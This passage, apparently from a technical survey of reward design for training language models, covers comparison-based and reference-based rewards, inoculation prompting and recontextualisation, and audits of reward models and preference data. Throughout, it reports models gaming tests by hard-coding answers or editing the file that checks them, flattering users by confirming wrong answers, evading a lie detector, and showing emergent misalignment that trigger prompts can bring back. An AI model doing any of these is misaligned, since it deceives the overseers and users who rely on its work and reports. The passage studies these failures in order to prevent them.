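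PAR also mattered less with GRPO. On Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% during GRPO training on raw scores, while the PAR run ended near 62%. On Qwen3-4B, raw scores did slightly better than PAR, with 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that PAR helps mainly by stabilising the critic, which GRPO doesn't have. Another reason may be that GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which partly undoes PAR's flattening.

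### Counting wins

Generative reward models give verdicts rather than scores, so there are no scores to subtract. Wang and colleagues' ranking-based reward construction (RRC) counts wins instead of using the judge's probabilities, because those tend to cluster near 0 or 1 when the judge reasons before giving its verdict. In a related judge that labels one response at a time, 88% of probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

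In *self-competitive ranking*, the policy writes eight responses to a prompt and the judge compares all 28 pairs. Each response earns 0.1 per win. In *anchor-guided ranking*, a fixed reference policy writes eight responses, called anchors, before training starts. The judge compares each new response with each anchor, and the new response again earns 0.1 per win. In both cases, RRC randomises which response the judge sees first. It can also ask the judge about each pair eight times and take the majority verdict.

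Verdicts among the policy's own samples can form cycles. Suppose A beats B by eight votes to none, B beats C by seven to one, and C beats A by five to three. Each sample has one win, so rewards based on win counts would be equal and give GRPO no training signal. RRC goes through the verdicts from most to least lopsided and drops any that contradicts those it has already kept. In this example, it keeps A over B and B over C, drops C over A, and gives A, B and C rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. This procedure approximates the *Kemeny rule*, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Leaving out this procedure lowered AlpacaEval 2 results by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter reward model and by 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. Anchor-guided ranking has no such step because it never compares the policy's samples with each other.

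The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama 3.1 8B, trained with GRPO to reason before answering. The reward models have 8 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the policy's win rate was 27.4%.

| Reward | One verdict per pair | Majority of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Score from a scalar reward model | 33.2% | – |
| Probability of beating the current policy's reference | 35.8% | – |
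| Wins against the other samples | 38.7% | 40.0% |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4% | 41.3% |

RRC's 5.5-point gain therefore includes 1.9 points from voting. On Arena-Hard v2, the same change of reward raised the result from 7.8% to 11.2%. Extra judge calls don't explain the whole improvement. When Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many judge calls as RRC, using 3-billion-parameter reward models, it reached at most 32.8%, compared with 36.4% for self-competitive ranking and 35.8% for anchors.

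Comparing outputs with anchors should take fewer comparisons than comparing them with each other when the group is large and the anchors are few. With eight outputs and eight anchors, it takes 64 comparisons instead of 28. Training with anchors was still faster, at 10.6 hours against 13.2, partly because the anchors were ready in advance.

Self-competitive ranking always produces the same total reward. Eight responses share 28 wins, so their average reward is 0.35 whether they are all excellent or all terrible. With a complete ranking, the best response always gets a GRPO advantage of 1.53. Gao and colleagues found this zero-sum tournament in GRPO, where it was a flaw when the reward included a diversity bonus. It does no harm here, because the aim is to favour whatever beats the policy's other responses. Team-GRPO, which tries to raise the group's total reward, would have no training signal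 because that total is fixed.

### Tournaments and criteria

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of comparisons by running a knockout tournament among the sampled responses. A tournament with eight responses takes seven comparisons. Each response earns a point for every round it wins. The method shuffles the responses, repeats the tournament several times and adds up the points. The judge follows a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for the prompt.

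They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports using web search. After one epoch, training with three tournaments per prompt scored 52.3 on Deep Research Bench, against 46.3 for comparing every pair and an average of 39.0 for methods that score each report separately. After two epochs, the best tournament setting scored 55.1 and the best other method 50.7. But the ten tournament settings ranged from 46.0 to 55.1, with one training run each, and scores did not rise steadily with more repeats. Six of the ten beat the best other method, so the advantage looks real, but choosing the best setting after seeing the scores exaggerates it.

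*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares every pair of eight sampled responses separately on each of three to five criteria. This produces a table of win rates, with a row for each response and a column for each criterion. A criterion gets more weight if it separates these responses well and doesn't duplicate another criterion, and these weights are blended with the importance each criterion had when the rubric was written. A response's reward depends on how close its row is to the best result on every criterion and how far it is from the worst. If all eight responses are equally accurate, accuracy doesn't affect their rewards, even if it matters most to the user.

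With Qwen3-8B as the policy, MatrixReward averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks. RRC's self-competitive ranking averaged 61.8, Tournament-GRPO 57.8, and the best method that scored responses separately 56.1. Comparing every pair beat tournaments on these benchmarks, the opposite of the result on research reports. Building the same table from separate scores instead of pairwise judgments lowered MatrixReward's average from 63.0 to 57.9, which is the strongest evidence for comparison. In both studies, however, the model that judged the training responses also graded the main benchmarks, so some of the gains may reflect that model's biases.

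### Measuring resemblance to a reference

A reward can also measure how similar a response is to the reference. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, built a reward model called POLAR that takes a prompt, a reference and a new response, and outputs one number. Its first stage of training uses no judgements of quality. Two responses, $a_1$ and $a_2$, come from one language model and a third, $b$, comes from another. The loss is

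$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, a_1, a_2) - r(x, a_1, b)\big)$$

where the first response in each bracket is the reference. Training therefore rewards POLAR for recognising which response came from the same model as the reference. Such data is cheap, because any collection of language models can generate it.

In the second stage, people rank three responses to a prompt by preference. The best becomes the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second-best above the worst. During reinforcement learning, each prompt comes with a reference answer, and the policy receives a higher reward for responses that POLAR scores as closer to it.

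Dou and colleagues trained four policies with PPO and tested them on 20 benchmarks. Training with the 7-billion-parameter POLAR raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 47.4 to 56.3. The best ordinary reward model, which had 72 billion parameters, raised it only to 49.6, but it was not given the reference answers that POLAR used.

A further comparison with InternLM3-8B, which started at 56.5, separates the effects of the reference and the first stage of training.

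| Reward model | 1.8B parameters | 7B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Human rankings only, no reference | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Human rankings, with reference | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Full POLAR training | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Access to the reference added one or two points, and training to recognise which model wrote a response added two or three more. POLAR also made better use of the references than imitation did. Training InternLM3-8B to copy the same answers barely changed its average, which ended at 56.4.

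A reward for resemblance can penalise a good answer that differs from the reference. Suppose the reference advises the student with the late assignment to send an apology, and the policy suggests visiting the professor during office hours. Even if the visit is better advice, POLAR may score it below a clumsy apology. A judge asked which answer is better could prefer the visit, but a reward for resemblance gives the policy no clear incentive to improve on the reference. Human rankings in the second stage should reduce the problem, because POLAR learns from them which differences matter. But those rankings always use the best response as the reference, so POLAR is never trained on an answer that is better than its reference. Dou and colleagues' main test of preference accuracy has the same design, so it doesn't measure this failure.

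On science and technology questions in that test, POLAR chose the better of the two remaining answers 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the best ordinary reward model. Dou and colleagues also tested the ordinary models with the reference in their prompts, and reported whichever result was higher, with or without it. Showing a reference to a model that hasn't been trained to use one evidently isn't enough to match POLAR. For a maths problem, a program can compare the final answer with a known correct one, whatever the method, but open-ended writing rarely has an equivalent check.

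References can also shape the reward through a rubric. For MatrixReward, a language model read four existing responses to each prompt, then wrote the criteria for that prompt. A response can meet these criteria without resembling any of the four. However, the criteria may omit something valuable that none of the four responses did, so a policy that does it earns no extra reward.

### Choosing the reference

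A weak reference stops providing a useful training signal once the policy surpasses it. If all eight samples beat all eight anchors, each earns 0.8 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. The reward curve then stays at its maximum, which can look like success even if the answers are still poor. If the reference is far too strong, every sample earns zero, so the advantages are again all zero.

When the reward is a curved function of the score, the effect of a strong reference depends on the formula. For a response that scores 5 below the reference, one more point adds 0.01 to the PAR reward and 0.99 to the log-sigmoid reward. PAR therefore works best with references at about the policy's starting level, because its curve is steepest when the response and reference scores are equal. The log-sigmoid reward can use a stronger reference, such as Wang and colleagues' 85% level, but if no response scores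 close to it, the reward is almost the same as the raw score and does little to prevent reward hacking.

The number of references matters more when rewards come from win-or-lose verdicts than when they come from scores. Fu and colleagues, who used scores, got about the same results with one reference per prompt as with ten, since the difference between two scores is already a finely graded reward. Shen and colleagues' contrastive rewards did benefit from more references on helpfulness, where the margin over ordinary PPO grew from 2.9 points with one reference to 18.5 with five. On harmlessness, the margin grew only from 15.7 to 17.7. A single verdict shows only whether the response won, so it takes eight references to give nine possible rewards. In the RRC experiments, results improved as the number of references grew, then levelled off or fell slightly by 256. Wang and colleagues suggest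 that so many references from one model become repetitive.

A fixed reference becomes outdated as the policy improves. Shen and colleagues propose a second round of training with new references from the improved policy, but leave this for future work. Continuously updating the reference keeps the comparison close, but it means that rewards from different points in training can't be compared. If the policy is scored against its own current responses, its average win rate stays at 50% however much it improves. Yang and colleagues therefore judged progress in their tournament runs by outside tests instead of the reward curve.

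Wang and colleagues argue that fixed anchors make training more stable because the target doesn't move, but their results only partly support this. Anchors beat self-competitive ranking by 1.3 points with the larger reward model and majority voting, but trailed by 0.3 with the smaller one. The probability method also used a moving reference, but it differed from anchor-guided ranking in the number of references and in how it turned verdicts into rewards. A controlled test would change only whether the anchors come from the starting policy or the current one, and keep the number of anchors and the counting method the same.

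Equally strong anchors can still favour different responses. Among the five people choosing colours, red beats a green anchor every time and blue beats it 60% of the time, so green anchors give red the higher reward. If half the anchors are red and half are blue, blue gets the higher reward. Traits the anchors share can have the same effect in ordinary text. If they all come from a model that writes rambling answers, a short answer may beat every one of them mainly because it is short, and adding more anchors from that model won't correct the bias.

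## Experiments that keep the reward and change the prompt

Training changes the probability of a response to a particular prompt. Developers can therefore keep the responses and rewards, rewrite the prompts, and teach the model something different. Suppose a model writes code that passes the one test it can see and fails on every other input. Rewarding that code teaches the model to cheat if the prompt was an ordinary programming problem, but to follow instructions if the prompt asked for code that passes only the visible test.

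### Requesting the unwanted behaviour

Two groups published this idea in October 2025 under the same name, *inoculation prompting*. Both tested it on supervised fine-tuning.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on solutions to simple Python problems. Every solution hard-coded the answer to the one test in the prompt. During training they added an instruction such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case", and they removed it for evaluation. These models cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained on unmodified prompts. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model also solved more problems than it had before training, probably because the cheating examples taught it correct syntax and how to follow instructions.

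Two baselines did worse. In one, the model was trained on unmodified prompts and told at test time to write a general solution. In the other, the training prompts included irrelevant instructions, such as not to write any code in C#. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, repeated the coding test with three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters. Hard-coding on ordinary prompts fell from 87–99% of solutions to about 5%. They used a variant called stratified inoculation, which also mixes in clean examples, so the prompt may not account for the whole fall.

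In another of Wichers and colleagues' tests, every training example showed a user proposing the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and a response that praised the user and confirmed the answer. Gemma 2B learned from this to confirm wrong answers too. Adding a note to the prompt that the user's solution was correct reduced the problem, though "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly failed to reduce agreement with wrong answers.

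Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed the same selectivity in *Inoculation Prompting*, using two traits that always occurred together in the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on maths solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters, then tested it with a neutral prompt that asked for concise answers.

| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
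|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always write in capitals | 0% | 96% |

The model trained with the neutral instruction usually showed both traits. Each inoculated model mostly showed only the trait that its instruction left out, although no training example had one trait without the other. But the 75% figure dropped to 35% when the test prompt didn't ask for concise answers.

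Tan and colleagues also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on narrow data, such as insecure code, makes a model express harmful views on unrelated subjects. Training GPT-4.1 on such data under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated the broader misalignment, but the model still wrote insecure code. A placebo prompt that was worded much like a successful one but didn't mention errors in the code didn't reduce the misalignment.

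### What the prompt leaves to learn

Imitating a response changes the model less if the response was already likely. In a softmax policy with two options, imitating a behaviour of probability $p$ raises its logit by $1 - p$. If the model cheats 5% of the time on an ordinary prompt and 80% of the time when the prompt asks it to, asking reduces the increase from 0.95 to 0.20.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe this with a log-ratio. Adding an instruction $s$ to the prompt changes the starting model's log-probability for a response by

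$$A(y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, s) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Let $q$ be the distribution of responses in the training data. The reward that would turn the starting model into $q$ is $\beta \log (q / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which has the same form as DPO's implicit reward. When the starting model sees the instruction, this becomes

$$\beta \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, s)} = \beta \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta A(y)$$

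The instruction therefore subtracts $\beta A(y)$ from the reward that training has to account for. Suppose 95% of the training data are cheats. On an ordinary prompt, where the model starts out cheating 5% of the time, training must raise the log-odds of cheating by 5.9 to match the data. If the instruction has already raised the rate to 80%, training must raise the log-odds by only 1.6.

Wichers and colleagues add a second factor, which is how much of the change learned under the instruction carries over to prompts without it. In their approximate model, the behaviour's frequency on ordinary prompts changes by

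$$k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

where $T^*$ is its frequency in the training data, $T_s$ is its frequency when the untrained model sees the instruction, and $k$ is the share that carries over. With $k = 1$, cheating in the example rises by 15 percentage points, compared with 90 without inoculation. If the instruction elicits more of the behaviour than the data contain, training makes the behaviour rarer than it was at the start.

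In tests with GPT-4.1 mini, $k$ was close to 1 for a range of traits. Inoculating against brevity let the model learn playfulness without becoming terse. But when the training responses were both empathetic and playful, inoculating against playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the instruction to be playful had already made the model's responses somewhat more playful and empathetic.

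The theory implies that instructions that elicit more of a behaviour should inoculate better. In four tests, the correlation between elicitation and inoculation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. Qwen2-7B was an exception: none of the instructions made it cheat before training, but they still inoculated it. This may be consistent with the log-ratio account, because an instruction could raise a cheat's probability from one in a billion to one in ten thousand, a log-ratio of 11.5, and a test that samples a few hundred answers would probably still find no cheating.

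Tan and colleagues tested more directly whether the model's expectations matter. They first trained a model to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers. When the prompt in this second stage was neutral, the model began to answer in German as Bob too, but when the prompt was "You are Alice", it kept answering in Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, using the "You are Alice" prompt did not stop the German answers from spreading. A similar experiment with capital letters instead of German produced a weaker effect.

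### Preference pairs

For DPO, Bhalla and colleagues put the log-ratio inside the loss on each pair:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\, \Delta_\pi + \lambda\, \Delta_A\big)$$

Here $\Delta_\pi$ is the policy's log-ratio for the chosen response minus its log-ratio for the rejected one, with both log-ratios taken against the reference model on the ordinary prompt. $\Delta_A$ is $A(y_w) - A(y_l)$, the amount by which the instruction already favours the chosen response, and $\lambda$ is the weight on $\Delta_A$.

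Suppose that 73% of the time, labelers choose an answer agreeing that muscle turns into fat over one correcting the claim. With $\beta = 0.1$, ordinary DPO would move the log-odds by 10 towards agreement. If a note saying the user is right moves them by 10 on its own, then with $\lambda = 0.1$ the best value of $\Delta_\pi$ is zero, so the policy has nothing left to learn from these labels. As in ordinary DPO, this optimum exists only if each pair has many labels. With a single label, the note only reduces the pair's initial weight from 0.5 to 0.27, so inoculation would slow the learning of agreement but not limit it.

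The formula also depends on where developers put the instruction. If they add it to every prompt for both the policy and the reference model, every pair still starts with a weight of 0.5. Any protection must then come from the policy learning to behave that way only when the instruction is present.

Bhalla and colleagues tested inoculation by planting traits in Olmo 3's training data, including cheerfulness, overconfidence and a habit of discussing goblins. They rewrote the responses to 5% of the fine-tuning prompts to show a trait, and for 5% of the DPO prompts they made new pairs in which only the chosen response had that trait. After training on one version of this data, Llama 3.1 8B discussed goblins in half of its answers to a set of benchmark questions. Inoculation substantially reduced most of the traits, though by different amounts.

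Inoculation did less well on a problem already present in the data. Ordinary DPO on this dataset made models refuse harmful requests less often, and inoculation gave no consistent improvement, so Bhalla and colleagues dropped it from that experiment. Subtracting a measure of the unwanted behaviour from the reward worked better. The evidence that inoculation works with preference pairs is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it works with imitation, and the clearest success involves traits that the researchers had planted and could describe exactly.

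### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training responses, so an instruction to cheat also produces more cheating to reinforce. Suppose a softmax policy has two options, and cheating earns a reward of 1 while the other option earns 0. The average push on cheating is then $p(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability of cheating. An instruction that raises this probability from 1% to 50% raises the push from 0.01 to 0.25. If the model were instead trained to imitate examples of cheating, the same instruction would cut the push from 0.99 to 0.50. Inoculation can therefore speed up the learning of a rare cheat in reinforcement learning, and it protects users only if the model learns to cheat only when instructed.

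*Countdown-Code* (2026) uses arithmetic puzzles in which the model can cheat by editing the file that checks its answer. Two Qwen models were trained with a sentence about passing the test added to the prompt. They cheated nearly 100% of the time when the sentence was present and almost never when it was absent.

Other results are weaker. In coding tasks in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models trained with inoculation cheated 23% to 45% of the time, depending on the test prompt, with margins of error of 10 to 17 points. Models given ordinary training cheated 49.8% of the time under the prompt used in training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares inoculation with penalties for detected cheating, using Qwen3-4B on coding tasks and on medical conversations that partly reward sycophancy. Unlike inoculation, penalties require a detector. In a literature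 review, Africa and Holmes say inoculation only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

Kohonen argues in a LessWrong post that developers shouldn't use inoculation against reward hacking at all, and that its proper use is to stop bad behaviour in training from spreading to other situations. Some industry use fits that description. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic used inoculation as a backup against misaligned generalisation in Claude Mythos Preview, and in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6.

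### Writing under one prompt, training under another

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, by Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, describes *recontextualisation*, a method that avoids asking the model to cheat while it writes. The model first writes responses under a prompt that discourages the bad behaviour, and the usual reward function scores them. Training then updates the model as if it had written those responses under a more permissive prompt. Any cheating that still earns reward is therefore reinforced only under a prompt that allowed it, and good behaviour is reinforced even under that prompt.

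One test used tasks whose stated grading rules were easy to exploit, for example by repeating keywords. For each task, the researchers sampled 50 responses from GPT-4.1 mini and fine-tuned the model on the one that best exploited the rules. Exploitation increased when the same prompt was used to generate the responses and to train on them, whether that prompt encouraged exploitation, discouraged it or didn't mention it. It fell only when the training prompt was more permissive than the generation prompt. A general request to overfit to the grading criteria worked better than one naming the specific trick, so developers may not need to predict each trick. Because the model learned by imitating selected responses, the test is only indirect evidence about policy-gradient training.

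Another test used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B with a reward model that favoured lies that escaped a lie detector. When the detector caught 70% of lies, recontextualisation produced less deception than ordinary training. The researchers later found that this might be due to GRPO's clipping rather than the prompt's meaning. Changing the prompt between generating the responses and training on them altered the responses' probabilities so much that clipping removed many of them from the update. Random prompts gave comparable results, as did ordinary training with a similar pattern of clipping.

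When the detector caught 95% of lies, the reward needed little correction. Ordinary training cut deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualisation cut it to 6.0% and scored slightly lower on the reward for honest, high-quality answers. Recontextualisation can also weaken instruction-following, since it trains the model on responses that don't follow the prompt.

### Honest answers that taught cheating

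Reversing the two prompts can make a model cheat more even if every answer in the training data is honest. Tan and colleagues cite a case study by Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner in which removing the context that explained a model's behaviour increased reward hacking. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini programming problems with one incorrect test each, and urged it in the prompt to pass the tests even by special-casing its solution. It cheated 28% of the time. They kept only honest solutions, checked many of them by hand, and ended up with 146.

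Training on these examples with the original prompt reduced cheating, but training on them without it raised cheating above its starting level on new problems of the same kind. This increase was nearly as large as the one from ordinary training on examples that were all cheats, with the encouraging prompt left in.

The log-ratio suggests why. The model had written these responses with the encouraging instruction, so they contained more of whatever that instruction makes likely. Once the researchers removed the instruction, the model had to learn those features as its normal behaviour, and the implied reward included $A(y)$ as a positive term. Filtering removed the cheating but left the reasoning that came before the answer. In half of the examples, the model mentioned the tests in its reasoning, and in 32% it stated an intention to pass them.

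The effect also appeared in models that hadn't written the examples. Training on them without the prompt made GPT-4o cheat more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which cheated often to begin with, cheated less after this training, but still more than after training with the prompt. The researchers ran the experiment only on this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. They didn't test whether the reasoning is responsible by training on the answers alone.

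### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

An inoculated model may still have learned the behaviour and may show it when its input resembles the training prompt. Tan and colleagues studied models trained on insecure code with prompts that presented the code as teaching material. When given the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", these models gave some broadly misaligned answers, while the original model gave none. Africa and Holmes cite a 2026 finding that statements worded like an inoculation prompt can trigger misalignment even if they mean the opposite.

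Inoculation can also make models more willing to misbehave on request, as it did in two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested. According to Anthropic's summary of that study, training for more epochs sometimes weakened the protection.

Africa and Holmes tried to remove the trigger by replacing the English instruction with an invented token. They taught the frozen model what the token means, using about a thousand matched pairs of answers with and without the trait. They then used the token as the inoculation prompt and deleted it before deployment so that users couldn't type it. After stratified inoculation on reckless advice and similar data, typing the English instruction made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned in the informative comparisons. With the invented token, the figure was at most 8%. Results on the coding test were more mixed when prompts asked for hard-coded solutions.

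| Model | Before training | After English inoculation | After token inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.5% | 75.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.9% | 80.1% | 73.7% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 40.1% | 80.9% | 10.4% |

English inoculation more than doubled hard-coding on request in Qwen and OLMo. Gemma nearly always complied before training, so its figures are little evidence about a learned trigger. The token method failed on sycophancy and harassment, and it made OLMo lose some of the useful behaviour in the advice data. The method also hides the trait without deleting it. An attacker with access to the weights could find strings that partly restored the reckless advice in Gemma and OLMo, though not in Qwen.

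Two other 2026 refinements also use triggers that are harder to type. One adds a password to the English instruction so that developers can block the password later, but in Africa and Holmes's tests, variants of the password still brought the behaviour back. The other replaces the instruction with a frozen LoRA adapter. This change weakened the trigger in two of three models but erased the useful behaviour.

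Part of inoculation's effect may come from training on any fixed prompt, whatever it requests, according to 2026 work by Riché and Warncke that Africa and Holmes summarise. In Wichers and colleagues' formula, a prompt that is always present in training and absent afterwards could lower $k$ regardless of its content. That would reduce the learning of useful behaviour as well as harmful behaviour, whereas a prompt that elicits one trait mainly reduces the learning of that trait. Irrelevant instructions and the placebo prompt gave poor results, which suggests that most of the benefit in the two original studies came from the prompt's meaning.

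### Describing the evaluator

Prompts can also describe how the training signal is flawed. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) labels each training example with a description of its evaluator, then prompts the trained model with a label describing a better evaluator.

In their imitation test, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on political articles written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. When each training article was labelled with its viewpoint and the label at test time was "UNBIASED", 64.8% of results were even-handed. Training without labels gave 49.8%, and training with shuffled labels gave 49.4%, so the extra text alone didn't help. The original model scored 82.0%, so correct labels prevented just under half of the drop caused by training on the biased articles without labels. The grader was a language model from the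 same family as the one that wrote the articles, which may have affected the scores.

The reinforcement learning test used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to judge users' answers to one-digit additions. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing, with $s$ between 0.5 and 1.5. A label in the prompt gave the value of $s$, and the final test set this label to zero. The model then wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with shuffled labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs. The model learned to use the label in six of them and remained sycophantic in the other three.

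The reward explains why the labels could help. If $s$ averages 1, a model that isn't shown $s$ earns as much on average by agreeing with a wrong answer as by correcting it. A model that is shown $s$ earns more by correcting the user whenever $s$ is below 1. Training therefore already rewarded honesty under the stricter labels, and the final test only required the model to extend that pattern to an even stricter label.

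## Audits of reward models and preference data

Researchers can inspect a reward model or a set of preference labels directly to investigate what behaviour it will encourage, instead of training a policy, which is slow and expensive. They can compare the scores a reward model gives to different kinds of answer, or look for what the chosen responses in a dataset have in common.

### Scoring agreement against correction

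In theory, weak optimisation makes sycophancy more common if answers that agree with a false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it. Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models meet this condition. They took factual questions from existing test sets and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure, and in others the user challenges the model's first answer and asks "Are you sure?"

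For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put factual accuracy first. Three reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored all the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user's view had a higher average score than those written to put accuracy first. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the model than when the user suggested an answer.

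These reward models are small and old, so the figure is a poor guide to the ones developers use today. The gap may also partly reflect style. The instructions for agreement told the model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, which probably made those answers more assertive, and a reward model may score an assertive or encouraging tone higher regardless of accuracy. Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or sentiment. One of their example prompts has no factually correct answer, since the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

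### Predicting the direction of change

They next tested whether the sign of the gap predicts behaviour. They split the prompts into those where agreement had the higher average score and those where correction did, then ran best-of-N on each group with the same reward model. This time the responses came from a different model, a supervised fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, which was given no instruction to agree or correct. As N grew, sycophancy became more common in the first group and less common in the second.

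One reward model can therefore push the same behaviour in opposite directions. The reward model and the method of selection were the same for both groups, but the groups differed in how agreement scored against correction on each prompt. An overall figure can hide this. Suppose a policy agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time on every prompt, and the reward model scores agreement 0.5 higher than correction on 35% of prompts and 0.5 lower on the rest. With $\beta = 1$, training raises agreement to 41% on the first group and lowers it to 21% on the second. The overall rate falls from 30% to 28%, which looks like a slight improvement even though the model has become clearly more sycophantic on 35% of prompts.

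The test was partly bound to succeed because the same reward model defined the groups and picked the winners. It could still have failed if answers written under instructions had scored differently from those a model gives unprompted, or if a few very high scores had outweighed the average, as in the theoretical case where rare corrections score 5. Neither problem was large enough to reverse the trend in either group.

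Best-of-N is an imperfect substitute for training because it treats each prompt separately. A policy that learns to agree on a third of the prompts could also start agreeing more often on the others. Shapira and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with a public checkpoint trained from it with PPO, and the checkpoint was more sycophantic. However, that checkpoint was probably trained against a reward model they hadn't measured, and a higher overall rate doesn't show whether PPO increased sycophancy in one group of prompts and reduced it in the other. Training a policy against one of the measured reward models and reporting each group separately would settle the question.

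### What people's choices favour in seven datasets

Scoring agreement against correction requires knowing in advance which behaviour to look for. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method that finds the behaviours automatically. They turn both responses in each comparison into vectors, subtract one vector from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a vector with only a few features from a longer list, here about 4 of 32. They then use a language model to describe each feature in words, and a regression to estimate how much the feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, with the difference in length held constant.

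Using so few features loses some information, but they still achieved, on average, 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset, some annotators had explained why they chose a response. 60% of those explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset could reveal from those its labels do reveal. If both responses in every pair take a secular view, the labels cannot show whether people prefer secular answers to religious ones. Annotators for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with the question. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses that expressed diverse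 values, and these differ more in substance, such as whether they discuss social justice.

The labels also favour different features in different datasets. The table gives some of the estimated changes in win rate, in percentage points, when a response has a given feature.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
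| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The datasets conflict most sharply over refusals. This may be partly because people on Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own prompts, so a vote against a refusal often comes from the person whose request the model refused. Jokes also raise a response's chance of winning on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lower it in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets to train one reward model, which makes the source of each pair another piece of hidden context.

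When Movva and colleagues read the pairs behind the sustainability result, they found that the advice about sustainability in the rejected responses was mostly irrelevant to the question. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation for the rejections, since three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. But a reward model trained on these labels might give environmental advice lower scores even when it is relevant.

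Annotators also disagree within a dataset. In the Community Alignment dataset, annotators usually choose lists over paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them prefer paragraphs. Fitting a separate weight for this feature to each annotator only slightly improved predictions of that annotator's later choices.

### Reversing a thousand labels

The labels that had caused the most concern came from Chatbot Arena pairs where the refusal feature was most active. In these pairs, one response correctly refused a harmful request and the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest, then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the modified dataset.

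After researchers corrected a small set of preference labels, their reward model's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so training on the original labels had led the model to choose unsafe answers with some consistency. Accuracy on the other questions, including mathematics and instruction-following, stayed within the margin of error. The texts were the same before and after the correction, so this is good evidence that the labels caused the problem. But the researchers didn't train a policy against the corrected reward model, so they don't show whether it would lead a chatbot to refuse harmless requests as well.

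Chatbot Arena ranks language models by the same votes. With the swapped labels, the scores of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 Elo points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Features that are favoured only in some contexts

A feature's average effect across a dataset can still mislead. If refusals are more common among chosen responses, a model trained on the labels may learn to refuse dangerous requests, or to refuse ordinary requests for advice. Bhalla and colleagues therefore measured how each feature's effect varies between groups of pairs. They applied their method to Dolci, the preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs used to train Olmo 3's instruct models.

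The researchers first ran a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and clustered related features. They then sorted the preference pairs into 512 groups by which features appeared in either response, regardless of whether that response was chosen or rejected. Two pairs about graphic violence can therefore end up in the same group even if labelers chose the refusal in one and rejected it in the other.

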